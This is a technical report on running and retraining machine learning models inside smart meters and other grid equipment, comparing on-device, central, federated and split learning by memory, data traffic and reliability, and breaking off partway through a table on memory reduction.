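# Machine learning models that run and retrain inside smart-grid equipment: reliability, update frequency and operational risk

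## Machine learning inside meters and other grid equipment

Electricity networks contain many millions of small computers, inside smart meters, transformer monitors, solar inverters and the relays that disconnect faulty lines. Most run fixed programs written by engineers, but utilities and researchers are now putting machine learning models on some of them. A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training program fits to past data. Such a model may forecast how much power a solar roof will produce tomorrow, or detect an electric car charger from a home's power use.

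Some researchers also want the equipment to retrain its model. In *On-Device Training of PV Power Forecasting Models in a Smart Meter*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained solar forecasting models on an ordinary mass-produced meter, citing lower communication costs, quicker model updates and customer privacy. But retraining in the field brings risks that a fixed program does not have. The computer may run out of memory partway through, or the training may finish normally but produce a worse model. Because a utility installs the same software in thousands of devices, one mistake can affect many of them at once.

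### From the substation to the home

Power leaves the high-voltage transmission network at a substation, where transformers lower its voltage. Medium-voltage lines, called feeders, carry it to distribution transformers on poles or concrete pads, which lower the voltage again. In the United States, one distribution transformer commonly supplies five to eight homes. Short low-voltage lines connect it to each home's meter. Power used to flow along this route in only one direction, but rooftop solar panels and batteries now send some of it back, through a part of the network where utilities have few instruments.

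An edge device is a computer inside grid equipment near the customer or feeder. The most common one is the smart meter, which records consumption and voltage and sends the readings to the utility. In many networks the readings go first to a data concentrator, which collects them from a neighbourhood's meters and passes them on. A transformer monitor measures load, voltage and temperature at the distribution transformer. Upstream of the transformer, a feeder terminal reports fault currents and opens or closes switches on command. An inverter turns the direct current from panels or batteries into the alternating current of the grid and can adjust how much it delivers. A protection relay, in the substation or along the feeder, measures current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker to open when a line has a fault.

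| Edge device | Typical computer | Typical years in service | Work that a model must share the computer with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart meter | Microcontroller; in some newer meters, a microprocessor running Linux | 15–20 | Metering, billing records, display, encryption, communication |
| Data concentrator | Microprocessor, often running Linux | 10–15 | Polling meters, storing readings, relaying commands |
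| Transformer monitor or feeder terminal | Microcontroller or small microprocessor | 10–15 | Sampling, alarms, switching, communication |
| Inverter | Real-time microcontroller, often with a second chip for communication | 10–15 | Driving the power electronics, safety shutdown |
| Protection relay | Signal processor with dedicated real-time software | 15–20 | Continuous fault detection, event recording |

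A microcontroller puts a processor, memory and storage on one cheap chip, while a microprocessor is faster and works with separate, much larger memory. Texas Instruments, which sells both, notes that most smart meters can use either. The choice matters a great deal for machine learning because the devices differ so much in speed and memory. *Quantum Technologies and Edge Devices in Electrical Grids* (Hoegen, Glebke and colleagues, 2026) describes low-end devices with clock speeds in megahertz and memory and storage in kilobytes, and middle and high-end devices that reach gigahertz and gigabytes. The meter that Huang's team used is near the upper end, with four processor cores, 984 MB of memory and 977 MB of flash storage, 478 MB of which is free for use.

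Even in a capable meter, a forecasting model has to share hardware with other tasks. Design & Reuse's *Critical Building Blocks of Smart Meters* explains that one microcontroller commonly handles every task in the meter, from measurement to display. Landers, writing for Texas Instruments in 2018, advised meter makers to choose chips with plenty of flash storage, since it must hold several sets of communication software and leave room for secure updates. The model can use only the remaining capacity, and it must not delay billing records.

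*Room for the future* (2020), from the manufacturer Landis+Gyr, puts the life of a smart meter at about 15 years, and *Ensuring Data Integrity in Smart Meters through Embedded File Systems*, from Embedded Computing Design, gives 15 to 20. A meter installed in 2026 could therefore still be in use in 2041 with its original memory.

### Forecasting, control and protection

A model in an edge device can have one of three jobs, which differ in how quickly the device must respond and in what happens when it responds wrongly.

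Forecasting looks minutes to days ahead. In the solar experiments by Huang's team, the meter stores output every 15 minutes, which makes 96 readings a day, and the model predicts the reading 24 hours later from recent readings alone:

$$P_{t+h} = f(P_t, P_{t-1}, \ldots, P_{t-k})$$

Here *P* is the measured power, *t* is the present time step, *k* sets how far back the model looks and *h* is how many steps ahead it forecasts, in this case 96. The village network that supplied the data has a weak link to the main grid, unreliable communication with the control centre and no batteries. The model doesn't use weather data because none is available for the village. A poor forecast can do damage only if a person or a controller uses it to schedule a battery or cut solar output, and there is usually time to notice the mistake first.

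Control means adjusting equipment within seconds to minutes. When solar panels produce more than the neighbourhood uses, the surplus raises the voltage on the local line. An inverter can lower the voltage by reducing its output or by absorbing reactive power, which affects voltage without delivering energy. Hoegen and colleagues list an ideal communication delay of 300 milliseconds to 2 seconds for solar units and batteries, and of half a second to several minutes for flexibility, in which customers shift their consumption to help the grid. A bad control decision affects voltages and batteries immediately, and people often learn of it only afterwards.

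Speed is one of the main arguments for computing at the edge. Canary Media reported that Utilidata, which sells such technology, considers traditional low-bandwidth radio links from a control room too slow to coordinate devices as grid conditions change. The delays that Hoegen and colleagues list also suggest that some control tasks leave little time for a round trip to a distant server.

Hoegen and colleagues give 3 milliseconds as the ideal delay for a protection relay's trip signal to a circuit breaker, less than a sixth of one cycle of a 50-hertz current. A fault can start a fire or kill someone if the relay fails to trip, and customers lose power if it trips without cause. Operators have no time to intervene, so relays normally rely on fixed settings that engineers can check in advance. Researchers do study machine learning for protection, but flagging a suspicious waveform for a repair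 crew is a much easier task for a model than opening a breaker, because a wrong flag wastes the crew's time without cutting off power.

### Running a model and retraining it

On-device inference means running an already trained model on the edge device without changing it. The device puts recent measurements through a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions to get a result. On-device training changes the model's parameters on the edge device, using data the device has collected. The program makes a prediction, compares it with what the meter then measured, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Many systems instead use central training, in which a utility or vendor trains the model on a server and sends it to the devices.

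Huang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *On-Meter Graph Machine Learning*, tested inference on the same type of meter as the 2025 study. They trained two graph neural networks, which combine each solar system's own output with that of its neighbours, once on a desktop PC and then froze the parameters. To transfer the models to the meter, the team had to write an operation that one model needed but the standard file format for exchanging models lacked. The other model exported directly, but its results differed significantly from the original's until the team rewrote part of the calculation.

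After those repairs, the meter and the PC showed identical forecast errors. The more accurate model used at most 121 MB of memory and made more than 1,800 forecasts a second, while a meter with 15-minute data needs only one per interval. The other model needed 215 MB and made about 740 forecasts a second. The team ran both on recorded data from three homes, so this is a bench result, though a convincing one for meters of this class. It does not carry over to a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of memory. Hoegen and colleagues rate the practical feasibility of running AI directly on edge devices as low because most of those devices have weak processors. Both findings can be true because the tested meter has enough memory for these models and a small microcontroller does not.

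A model with frozen parameters can become less accurate because of drift, a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the quantity it predicts. For example, after a family buys an electric car, last week's evening load is no longer a good predictor of this week's. A model is stale if drift has increased its error since it was last trained. Age alone does not make a model stale, so it may work as well after two years as on its first day if the household's habits have not changed.

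### Measuring forecast error

A forecasting model should be compared with a simple baseline, usually a persistence forecast, which repeats the value from the same time on an earlier comparable day. Persistence needs no training and almost no memory, so there is little reason to put a model in a meter unless it is more accurate.

Two error measures recur in the literature. Mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, divides each error by the value actually measured and averages the results. Root mean square error divided by capacity squares the errors, averages them, takes the square root and divides by the largest output the system can deliver. With *y* for the measured value, *ŷ* for the forecast, *n* for the number of readings and *C* for the capacity:

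$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{y_i-\hat{y}_i}{y_i}\right| \qquad\qquad \frac{\text{RMSE}}{C} = \frac{100\%}{C}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}$$

Take an invented solar roof with a capacity of 5 kW and four readings from one day.

| Time | Measured (kW) | Model forecast (kW) | Persistence baseline: same time yesterday (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
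| 10:00 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 13:00 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 17:00 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The model's errors are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 kW. As shares of the measured values, these are 100%, 25%, 10% and 20%, so the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is 38.75%. The squared errors average 0.1225, so the root mean square error is 0.35 kW, or 7% of capacity. The persistence baseline's errors are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 kW. Its MAPE is 35.6% and its root mean square error is 0.5 kW, or 10% of capacity.

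The baseline is better on one measure and the model on the other because of the 07:00 reading. A miss of 0.2 kW hardly matters to the grid, but it counts as a 100% error because the panels were producing so little. MAPE is undefined at night because it divides by the output, which is zero. Dividing by capacity instead avoids this, but adding four night-time readings in which both the forecast and the output are zero then lowers the model's error from 7% to about 5% without improving the model.

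This affects how to read the smart-meter experiments. The 2025 and 2026 papers by Huang's team both use the name MAPE for root mean square error divided by capacity. Their printed formula also subtracts the result from one, which would turn the 7% above into 93%. The figures they report, between roughly 6% and 10%, make sense only as errors without that subtraction. Their data include nights, and neither paper compares the models with a persistence baseline, so an error of 9% shows that the meter can match a PC but not that the forecast is useful.

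### What is in service and what is on trial

The United States has about 119 million smart meters, or 72% of all electric meters, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *AMI 2.0* (2026). The title refers to the second generation of advanced metering infrastructure (AMI), which has more sensors and can analyse data in the meter. The laboratory rates this generation as commercially mature hardware, but most American households with a smart meter still have a first-generation one. Using the metering network to command inverters directly is still at an early pilot stage, according to the laboratory. Utilities' control software usually reaches an inverter over a cellular network or the customer's own internet connection.

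Daily Energy Insider reported in 2024 that the American utility Xcel Energy had installed some 2 million meters that can run applications. This is evidence only that the hardware is installed. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), in California, uses an application on the meter to keep a car charger within the limit of the home's electrical panel, according to EV Engineering & Infrastructure. The application does control equipment locally, but a simple rule can hold a charger below a limit, so we can learn little about machine learning from the programme.

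The clearest official account of the state of deployment also concerns PG&E. The California Energy Commission, in *Backup Materials for Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2026), proposed a grant of about $4.1 million to test on-meter applications in 9,000 homes between July 2026 and March 2030. The industry calls such applications distributed intelligence, and the Commission writes that their benefits "have not been fully operationalized". The planned applications would:

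- work out which transformer and which phase of the line each meter belongs to;
- monitor the load on transformers;
- find poor or failing connections;
- detect abnormal waveforms that may point to a fault;
- detect car chargers and manage their charging.

The California Energy Commission's July 2026 notice, *Edge Computing on Meters (ECOM)*, describes a project in which at least two applications must meet their performance criteria over a wider area than earlier pilots covered. One of the project's objectives is to integrate machine learning and gain experience with it, but the list of applications does not include on-device training. The plan is to monitor performance for at least a year, which would give regulators evidence on whether a larger rollout is worth its cost.

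Utilities have made more progress with AI outside the meter. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found them using it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and results that nobody can audit hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could later trace what information an AI system had used, what it did and why. In September, Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reported that New York's regulators had audited utilities' use of AI and warned of new risks to critical infrastructure. Subramaniam (2026), in *From Meters to Machine Learning*, surveyed utilities in the Indian states of Tamil Nadu and Odisha and concluded that digital infrastructure, compatible data and in-house skills will determine whether AI delivers results at scale.

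On-device training is at an earlier stage than any of this. Vendors promise it, but without field results in the case of one announcement, Enlit World's *Aclara to implement Utilidata’s AI in smart meters*, which carried the claim that local models in meters "will continuously learn". The strongest evidence is still the 2025 experiment by Huang's team, which used one type of meter and recorded data from six solar households.

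## Training a model on the device, and the alternatives

The argument for retraining a model inside a meter rests on four premises:

1. Sending data to a server is unreliable, costly or intrusive.
2. Models go stale, so somebody has to retrain them.
3. Retraining on local data restores the lost accuracy.
4. The device has enough memory, storage and processing time for the work.

Training on the device is justified only if all four premises hold. If the link to the server is good, a utility can retrain the model there with far more computing power, and if models stay accurate, they don't need retraining. The second and third premises concern how forecasts age over months and years, so testing them takes long retraining studies. The first and fourth are easier to check, by measuring how much data has to travel and timing the training on real hardware.

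### How much data has to travel

A forecasting model for one home needs little data. A meter that records every 15 minutes produces 96 readings a day, which take up 384 bytes at four bytes each. A year of readings takes up about 140 KB, less than a typical photograph. Encryption and message headers add to this, but most links could carry several times as much.

*Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (2024), a technology review for electric cooperatives, mentions metering networks that still deliver one reading a day at best. According to Electricity Forum's *AMI Communications and Network Resiliency*, utilities built their early radio networks for small, predictable meter readings, not detailed waveforms. The introduction to *FedAvg-P* explains that metering networks also usually branch like a tree, with few or no backup routes. When a data concentrator loses its connection, every meter behind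 it loses contact too.

A broken link only delays central training, though, because the meter can store its readings and send them later. Meanwhile, it can keep forecasting with the model it has, so the delay does harm only if that model goes stale before the link returns. This could happen in the village whose data Huang's experiment used, because its link is unreliable.

The need for fast answers is a separate argument for running models on the device, but a weaker one for training them there, because a model can be trained on a server beforehand and still answer quickly. Jackman, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-to-Cloud Computations-as-a-Service*, argue for placing computing near the equipment because relays and car chargers need answers within milliseconds. In their simulations, spreading the work across local, intermediate and cloud computers cut energy use by a median of 30% compared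 with using the cloud alone.

The case for local computing is much stronger when a model needs highly detailed data. Sense, which sells software for meters, estimates in its *AMI 2.0 Buyers Guide* that the most demanding uses transfer 30 to 100 MB a day from meter to cloud, at least 78,000 times the volume of 15-minute readings. Sense has a commercial interest in this estimate, but it also considers existing utility networks sufficient for many uses.

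Detailed data is also an issue in cost disputes. In its *AMI Communications Cost Allocation Report* (2020), the Australian distributor Powercor objected to its regulator's view that power-quality data from 1% of meters is enough to run a network. Powercor accepted sampling for simple voltage monitoring but expected it to weaken the detection of broken neutral wires, a dangerous fault that a utility has to find at each house.

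Training on the device keeps detailed meter readings in the house, which can protect customers' privacy. Iqbal, Gope and Sikdar (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Split Learning Framework for Smart Grid Load Forecasting*, point out that such readings can show when someone is at home, and even that they use medical equipment. Briggs, Fan and Andras (2021), in *Federated Learning for Short-term Residential Load Forecasting*, list privacy among the reasons people most often give for refusing a smart meter. But many utilities already collect readings every 15 or 30 minutes for billing, so their customers gain little privacy if a forecasting model trains on the same readings locally.

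The first premise therefore holds for isolated networks, high-resolution data, and customers whose utility does not collect interval readings. It is weak for the usual case, forecasting from 15-minute data the utility already has.

### Training on an ordinary meter

The best evidence for the fourth premise is a 2025 experiment by Huang and colleagues on a mass-produced meter not designed for training. The meter has four Cortex-A53 processor cores and 984 MB of memory. The team used recordings from six solar households, covering January to May 2024, to forecast output 24 hours ahead.

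They tried two kinds of model. The first, boosted trees, is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by those before it. The second, an LSTM (long short-term memory), is a recurrent neural network that processes past readings one at a time and carries forward a summary of what came earlier.

The meter had no programs for training models, so the team compiled Python and its supporting libraries for the meter's processor on another computer, then did the same for the tree software. For the neural network, the standard frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, did not fit into the 478 MB of free storage, and the team expected compiling them to be laborious even with enough room. They also could not find a free library for training an LSTM on such a device, so they wrote the network and its training code in C++, using a small library for matrix arithmetic. The code includes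 back-propagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and so which way to adjust it.

A utility using this approach would have to maintain the training code for the life of the meter. A mistake in back-propagation can be hard to notice because it may only make the model slightly worse without stopping the program. Here, the close match with the PC results suggests that the code is sound.

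The table gives the training times and errors. "Past readings" is the number of earlier measurements the model uses for each forecast, with 24 readings covering six hours and 96 covering a day. The last two columns give the results when the program stored its numbers in 32 bits instead of 64.

| Model and data | PC: time | PC: error | Meter: time | Meter: error | Meter, 32-bit: time | Meter, 32-bit: error |
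|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, six homes, about 12,000 readings each | 0.4–1.0 s | 8.2–9.5% | 204–268 s | 8.1–9.5% | – | – |
| LSTM, one home, 2,976 readings, 24 past readings | 6 s | 5.67% | 421 s | 5.69% | 184 s | 5.72% |
| LSTM, one home, 2,976 readings, 96 past readings | 25 s | 6.02% | 1,615 s | 5.97% | 706 s | 5.90% |
| LSTM, one home, 12,192 readings, 24 past readings | 26 s | 9.39% | 1,774 s | 9.38% | 774 s | 9.06% |
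| LSTM, one home, 12,192 readings, 96 past readings | 136 s | 9.40% | 7,043 s | 9.38% | 3,074 s | 8.77% |

The meter trained the trees in three and a half to four and a half minutes, while the PC needed less than a second. Training the LSTM on the meter took between seven minutes and almost two hours. The meter's models were never noticeably worse than the PC's.

Storing all numbers in 32 bits cut the time by more than half, and converting only half of the variables cut it by more than a third. Giving the LSTM a full day of past readings instead of six hours roughly quadrupled the time and brought no consistent gain in accuracy.

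Small differences in error mean little here. The error in the last row fell from 9.38% to 8.77% with 32-bit numbers, although less precise arithmetic should not improve a forecast. This is most likely due to chance variation in training, but the team gave only one result for each setting, so the size of that variation is unknown. The lower errors with 2,976 readings also do not show that a short history is better, because that series covers only 31 days, probably with a different test period, and errors are smaller as a share of capacity in a month of weak sunshine.

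Huang's team considered a training time of about 200 seconds short enough to retrain the model every hour. That is true for the trees, since training them would occupy the meter about 6% of the time, but the slowest version of the LSTM would still be training when the next hour's run was due. Hourly retraining would also be of little use, because one hour adds four readings to about 12,000 and the accuracy of a 24-hour forecast can't be measured until a day later. If the meter retrained once a night, even the slowest run in the table would fit.

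The experiment is a good test of whether a meter can complete the training, but it leaves most other practical questions open. The flaw in the printed error formula does not affect the comparison between meter and PC, because the team measured both in the same way. The missing persistence baseline matters more, because the trained model may be no more accurate than a forecast that repeats yesterday's output.

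The team also trained each model on a fixed set of recordings and did not retrain it as new data arrived. The results therefore do not show whether retraining restores accuracy or how hundreds of training runs would affect the meter.

The team also did not train models while the meter did its normal work. They reported time and error but not memory or processor use during training. Huang and colleagues measured processor use in the 2026 experiment on the same type of meter, but only for inference. Their more accurate model used more than two of the four cores while it ran. Training would occupy the processor for minutes or hours. The operating system can give metering priority, but somebody has to test whether this works before a utility relies on it.

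Smaller devices have even less memory. In *Exploring Lightweight Federated Learning for Distributed Load Forecasting*, Duttagupta, Zhao and Shreejith (2024) trained a network with 5,569 parameters on an Arduino, a cheap microcontroller board, using one day of data. Training and forecasting together used about 11% more energy than leaving the board idle. This is encouraging, but a mains-powered meter is far more likely to run out of memory than energy. The fourth premise is well supported for small forecasting models on meters with hundreds of megabytes of memory, at least in bench tests. On a typical microcontroller, it holds only for very small models or with help from a server.

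### Central training

In central training, each meter sends its readings to a server, where engineers clean the data, train several candidate models and compare them on later readings held out of training. They convert the best model into a format the meter can run and send it out as a software update. The meter runs the model with fixed parameters until the next update.

Huang's team trained models centrally in a 2026 experiment, and the better one had errors of 8.4% to 9.0% on three homes. The boosted trees trained on the meter in 2025 had errors in the same range. The comparison is rough because the two papers may not use the same test period, but it gives no sign that training on the meter produced better forecasts.

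Sending the finished model takes little bandwidth if the model is small. The network that Duttagupta and colleagues used would take up about 22 KB, so monthly updates would add less than 300 KB a year. Central training can also give each home its own model. If the server has the readings, it can train each model separately, or adapt a shared model to each home, in a small fraction of the time a meter would need.

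### Federated learning

Federated learning keeps the readings on the devices and combines what the devices learn from them. Chen, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Initialization Is Critical*, describe the standard procedure, federated averaging:

1. The server picks some of the meters and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these meters trains the model on its own readings for a few steps.
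3. Each meter sends its changed parameters back and keeps the readings.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to meters with more data, and the result becomes the new shared model.
5. The server starts the next round with a new selection of meters.

The averaging step is a single formula:

$$w^{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{N_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} N_j}\, w_k^{t}$$

Here $w^{t+1}$ stands for the parameters of the new shared model, $S_t$ for the meters selected in round *t*, $N_k$ for the number of readings on meter *k*, and $w_k^t$ for meter *k*'s parameters after local training.

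Averaging can cancel out useful updates from different homes. In an invented example, a shared parameter starts at 0.50. One home with 3,000 readings moves it to 0.60, because the home heats with electricity and uses more in cold weather. Another home with 1,000 readings heats with gas and moves it to 0.20. The average, weighted by number of readings, is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50, so the shared model does not change even though the training on both meters was useful.

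Researchers call this pull in different directions client drift, which is unrelated to the drift that makes a model stale. Chen and colleagues measured its effect on half-hourly data from up to 30 London homes. Across five comparisons, standard federated averaging had a mean squared error 27% to 82% higher than central training. They then had the server pass the model from meter to meter, with each starting where the last had stopped, and average the results at the end. This narrowed the gap to between 9% and 30%.

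The improvement requires more training time, because meters that train one after another take the sum of their individual training times. The experiment could not show this delay, since the team ran everything on one workstation with 512 GB of memory. The team also reported the lowest test error reached at any point in training, but a utility could not choose that point in practice because it would not yet have the test data.

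Results elsewhere depend heavily on how much data each device has and how much the devices differ. *FedAvgIm* (2026) describes a test with nine inverters, in which models learned how each inverter responds electrically to the grid. Central training was the most accurate and federated learning came close, while inverters that trained alone did worst because they had too little data. In a simulation of 100 London homes by Briggs and colleagues, however, separate models trained on each home alone did best. The average error was 4.8% higher for a single model trained centrally on all the data and 7.6% higher for federated learning, probably because one shared model could not fit the habits of 100 different households.

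The best results in that study came from training a shared model by federated learning and then fine-tuning it briefly on each home's own data. This lowered the average error by about 4.5% compared with purely local training. Briggs and colleagues did not fine-tune the centrally trained model in the same way, so the gain may come from fine-tuning rather than from federated learning.

Federated learning also suits some types of model better than others. In *On Electric Vehicle Energy Demand Forecasting and the Effect of Federated Learning* (2026), centrally trained boosted trees beat the best federated model on every dataset of car-charging demand. In *Federated Learning for Early Prediction of EV Charging Demand* (2026), federated training caused a moderate loss of accuracy for the best neural networks and a larger one for boosted trees and linear regression. A server can average two copies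 of a neural network parameter by parameter, but two decision trees that split the data differently have no matching parameters to average. Boosted trees are therefore a poor choice for federated learning, even though they were by far the quickest model to train on Huang's meter.

Federated learning may also move more data than central training. Labate, Thakur and Fortino (2026), in *Towards Secure and Scalable Energy Theft Detection*, give the formula for its traffic:

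$$\text{traffic} = 2 \times R \times K \times P \times B$$

*R* is the number of rounds, *K* the number of devices, *P* the number of parameters and *B* the bytes per parameter. The factor of 2 counts both the download and the upload. Over 80 rounds, the team calculated 122 MB of traffic for two devices and 305 MB for five, while sending all the training data to a server once would have taken about 100 MB. The team still lists a bandwidth reduction in every case, but it also says that 10 rounds would have been enough for good accuracy.

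The comparison would be far worse for real meters, because each simulated device held the records of thousands of customers. One customer's record in this dataset is 1,035 daily readings, or about 4 KB. A meter that took part in all 80 rounds would send and receive about 61 MB to avoid sending that 4 KB. Smaller models help, but not enough to reverse the result. With the network that Duttagupta and colleagues designed, 20 rounds would move about 890 KB per meter, while the 15 months of half-hourly readings used for training are about 90 KB.

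Federated learning also takes more work on the device. Briggs and colleagues found that it processed almost five times as many training examples as purely local training. If a device trained as fast as Huang's meter did on an LSTM with 24 past readings, this would take very roughly three hours per home instead of half an hour. Sorting homes into groups with similar updates after a few rounds, and then training one model per group, cut the work to a few minutes per home.

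Privacy is therefore the main reason to use federated learning with interval data, but the protection is incomplete because parameter updates can reveal something about the readings behind them. Labate and colleagues add random noise to each update before it leaves the device. More noise protects the readings better but makes the model less accurate.

### Split learning

Split learning is meant for devices that cannot train a whole model. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next, and split learning cuts the stack in two. One training step then works as follows:

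1. The device puts its readings through the first layers and sends the results, called activations, to the server.
2. The server puts the activations through the remaining layers and gets a forecast.
3. The server compares the forecast with the true value and works out the corrections for its own layers.
4. The server sends back the corrections that apply at the cut, and the device uses them to adjust its own layers.

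The device needs memory only for its small part of the model, but the two sides must exchange data at every step of training. In federated learning, a device can train for some time before it sends an update.

The corrections can be computed in different places. Iqbal and colleagues put the first part of the model at a grid station that serves a neighbourhood and the second part at the electricity provider. Each meter gets the first part from the grid station, runs its readings through it and measures the error, and the grid station adjusts the parameters. In their experiments, this performed as well as or better than central training.

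The paper also describes a weakness in split learning. If the device holds only a few layers, the activations resemble the original readings, and a server that knows the layout of those layers can reconstruct the private data quite accurately. Keeping more layers on the device protects the customer better but brings back the load that split learning was meant to remove. The paper's system estimates how much each batch of activations reveals, so that a meter can withhold any that reveal too much.

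In *Introducing edge intelligence to smart meters via federated split learning* (2024), Yehui Li and three colleagues tested the idea on meters with 192 KB of working memory, about one five-thousandth of the memory in Huang's meter. They combined split and federated learning to forecast the load of buildings and households. The meters did part of the training, and edge and cloud servers did the rest.

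The University of Hong Kong, where Yi Wang led the project, reported that the method reduced memory use by 95.5%, training time by 94.8% and communication by 50% within a distributed learning setup (HKU, 2024). The forecasts were about as accurate as, or better than, those of conventional models trained on powerful servers. The split was necessary because, if the reduced version just fits into the meter's 192 KB of memory, the full one would need about 4.3 MB, more than 20 times as much. The experiment shows that a microcontroller can take part in training, but such a meter still depends on servers to finish every step.

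The team published its code in September 2024, so others can repeat the experiment. Follow-up work has mostly used larger computers or simulations. The same Hong Kong group turned to appliance recognition, which uses a home's total consumption to infer which appliances are running. In *Lightweight Federated Learning for On-Device Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied federated learning to this task, targeting end devices such as meters.

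*PrivEdge* combines split and federated learning to detect electricity theft. Its developers trained the model offline and tested only inference on the device, a Raspberry Pi 4 (a small single-board computer) used in place of the meter's gateway. *Training the grid to spot cyberattacks without seeing your data*, an Asia Research News article, describes another laboratory prototype, in which several Raspberry Pis acted as meters and exchanged updates with a laptop. Prof Yeo, one of the researchers, called the work "an exploratory step". Neither project trained a model on meters in customers' homes.

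### Choosing between the options

The four options differ in how much data they move, how much computing the device does, how much they depend on the communication link, and who can check the result.

| Option | Data moved for training | Work on the device | Dependence on the link | Who can inspect the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device training alone | None | All of the training | None | Nobody, unless the device reports back |
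| Central training | Readings up, finished model down | Running the model only | Low; transfers can wait | The utility or vendor, before release |
| Federated learning | All parameters, down and up, in every round | All of the training, over many rounds | High in every round | The server's operator can test the shared model, but not on customers' readings |
| Split learning | Activations and corrections at every step | A small part of the training | High throughout training | The server's operator sees its own layers and the activations |

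Central training is usually the best starting point for forecasts from interval data. It puts the least work on the device and moves little data, and a server can retrain models for thousands of homes in the time a meter needs to retrain one. On-device training is more attractive where the link is very poor, or where the model needs detailed data that is too bulky or too private to send.

A poor link is a weak reason to choose federated or split learning, since both need a better connection than central training does. Even so, researchers have begun to design federated learning for weak metering networks. *Electrical Load Forecasting Over Multihop Smart Metering Networks With Federated Learning* (2025) covers networks in which messages pass from meter to meter. Its method divides each meter's resources to shorten delays, and has so far been tested only in simulation. Missed rounds can also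 affect accuracy. Duttagupta and colleagues found larger average errors in homes that had missed some updates, although some of these homes also used much more electricity, which itself makes errors larger.

The last column of the table may matter more to a utility than the others. Under central training, engineers can test one model before sending it to a million meters and keep a record of the version they sent. In federated learning they can test the shared model, but noise or encryption that hides individual updates also makes a faulty or deliberately poisoned update harder to find. With on-device training alone, each meter would soon hold a different model that no engineer had seen. Each meter could report its daily forecast error in a few bytes, which even a slow network can carry. The utility would then know which models are failing, but would also need the readings to find out why.

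## Failures from limited memory, storage and processing time

A meter that trains its own model can run out of memory, storage, processing time or power before it produces a new model to check. Operators can often spot this kind of resource failure more easily than a bad update, because the program stops or the device restarts, whereas in a bad update training finishes normally but leaves the model worse. A resource failure can also do more harm than a bad update, because the same computer records what the customer owes.

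Utilities have no service records of on-device training failing for lack of memory, storage or processing time, and there is little evidence on edge devices in general. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, sorted 1,003 studies of reliable and scalable computing by test method. About 84% used simulations, prototypes or test beds, and 16% used production data or systems in service. Studies of reliability at the edge relied mainly on simulations and test beds. The best available evidence is therefore indirect and consists of calculations, laboratory experiments and the failures of ordinary meters and other embedded devices that did no training.

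### Why training needs so much memory

To run a model, a device has to hold the parameters in memory, along with a few intermediate results that it can overwrite as it goes. Training takes more memory because back-propagation works backwards from the final error through every calculation that led to it. The device has to keep the intermediate results of those calculations, called activations, until the backward pass reaches them. It also has to store a gradient for each parameter, a number that gives the direction and size of the correction.

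Most training programs then pass the gradients through an optimizer, a rule that smooths the corrections with averages from earlier steps. These averages also take up memory. According to *Low-rank Gradient Approximation For Memory-Efficient On-device Training of Deep Neural Network* (2020), the momentum method doubles the memory the model occupies, and the widely used Adam method triples it.

Take an LSTM with one input, 32 hidden units, 96 time steps and batches of 16 sequences. The larger network that Huang and colleagues trained on their meter had these settings. An LSTM has four sets of weights, and the output layer adds another 33 parameters:

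$$4 \times \left[\,32 \times (1 + 32) + 32\,\right] + 33 = 4{,}385 \text{ parameters}$$

The parameters take up 35 KB when stored as 64-bit numbers. The activations need far more memory. At every time step of every sequence, each hidden unit produces six values that the backward pass needs: three gate values, a candidate value, the cell state and the hidden state.

$$96 \text{ steps} \times 16 \text{ sequences} \times 32 \text{ units} \times 6 \text{ values} \times 8 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.4 \text{ MB}$$

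The gradients and Adam's averages add another 105 KB, bringing the total for training to about 2.5 MB. That is nearly 70 times the roughly 37 KB needed to run the same model. Training would use about 0.25% of the memory in the 984 MB meter that Huang's team used, but it would need 13 times the entire memory of a 192 KB meter like those in the Hong Kong split-learning experiment.

The ratio of training memory to inference memory depends heavily on the model. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) describes a small image classifier trained on a microcontroller with 8 MB of additional memory. Training took about 750 KB and inference 235 KB. The ratio is only about three, partly because an image model doesn't have to store a sequence of 96 time steps.

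The symptoms of running out of memory depend on the device. On a meter that runs Linux, the operating system ends a program to free memory, and this may not be the training program unless engineers have set the priorities. A microcontroller without an operating system may restart, or a badly written program may overwrite other data. An operator in the control room might see unexplained restarts, or only that the model's version date has stopped changing.

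A training run that fits in memory during bench tests can still run out of memory in service. The survey *On-device Training* (2022) warns that on mobile devices the operating system and background programs make the amount of free memory unpredictable. A Linux meter that downloads new firmware during training could have the same problem, though this is an inference from phones. The developers of the image classifier avoided the problem by reserving all the large blocks of memory once, at start-up. If a reservation fails, their device halts with an error message. In a meter, only the training program should halt. Memory reserved this way is unavailable to other tasks even between training runs.

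### Cutting the memory, and what it costs

Engineers can shrink the LSTM example considerably without changing the model. The table shows the effect of adding one change at a time, in rounded figures.

| Change, on top of those above it | Activations | Parameters, gradients, optimizer | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 16 sequences at once, 64-bit numbers | 2,359 KB | 140 KB | 2,500 KB | – |
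| One sequence at a time | 147 KB | 140 KB | 288 KB | Less parallel work, so slower training |
| 32-bit numbers | 74 KB | 70 KB | 144 KB | Less precision |
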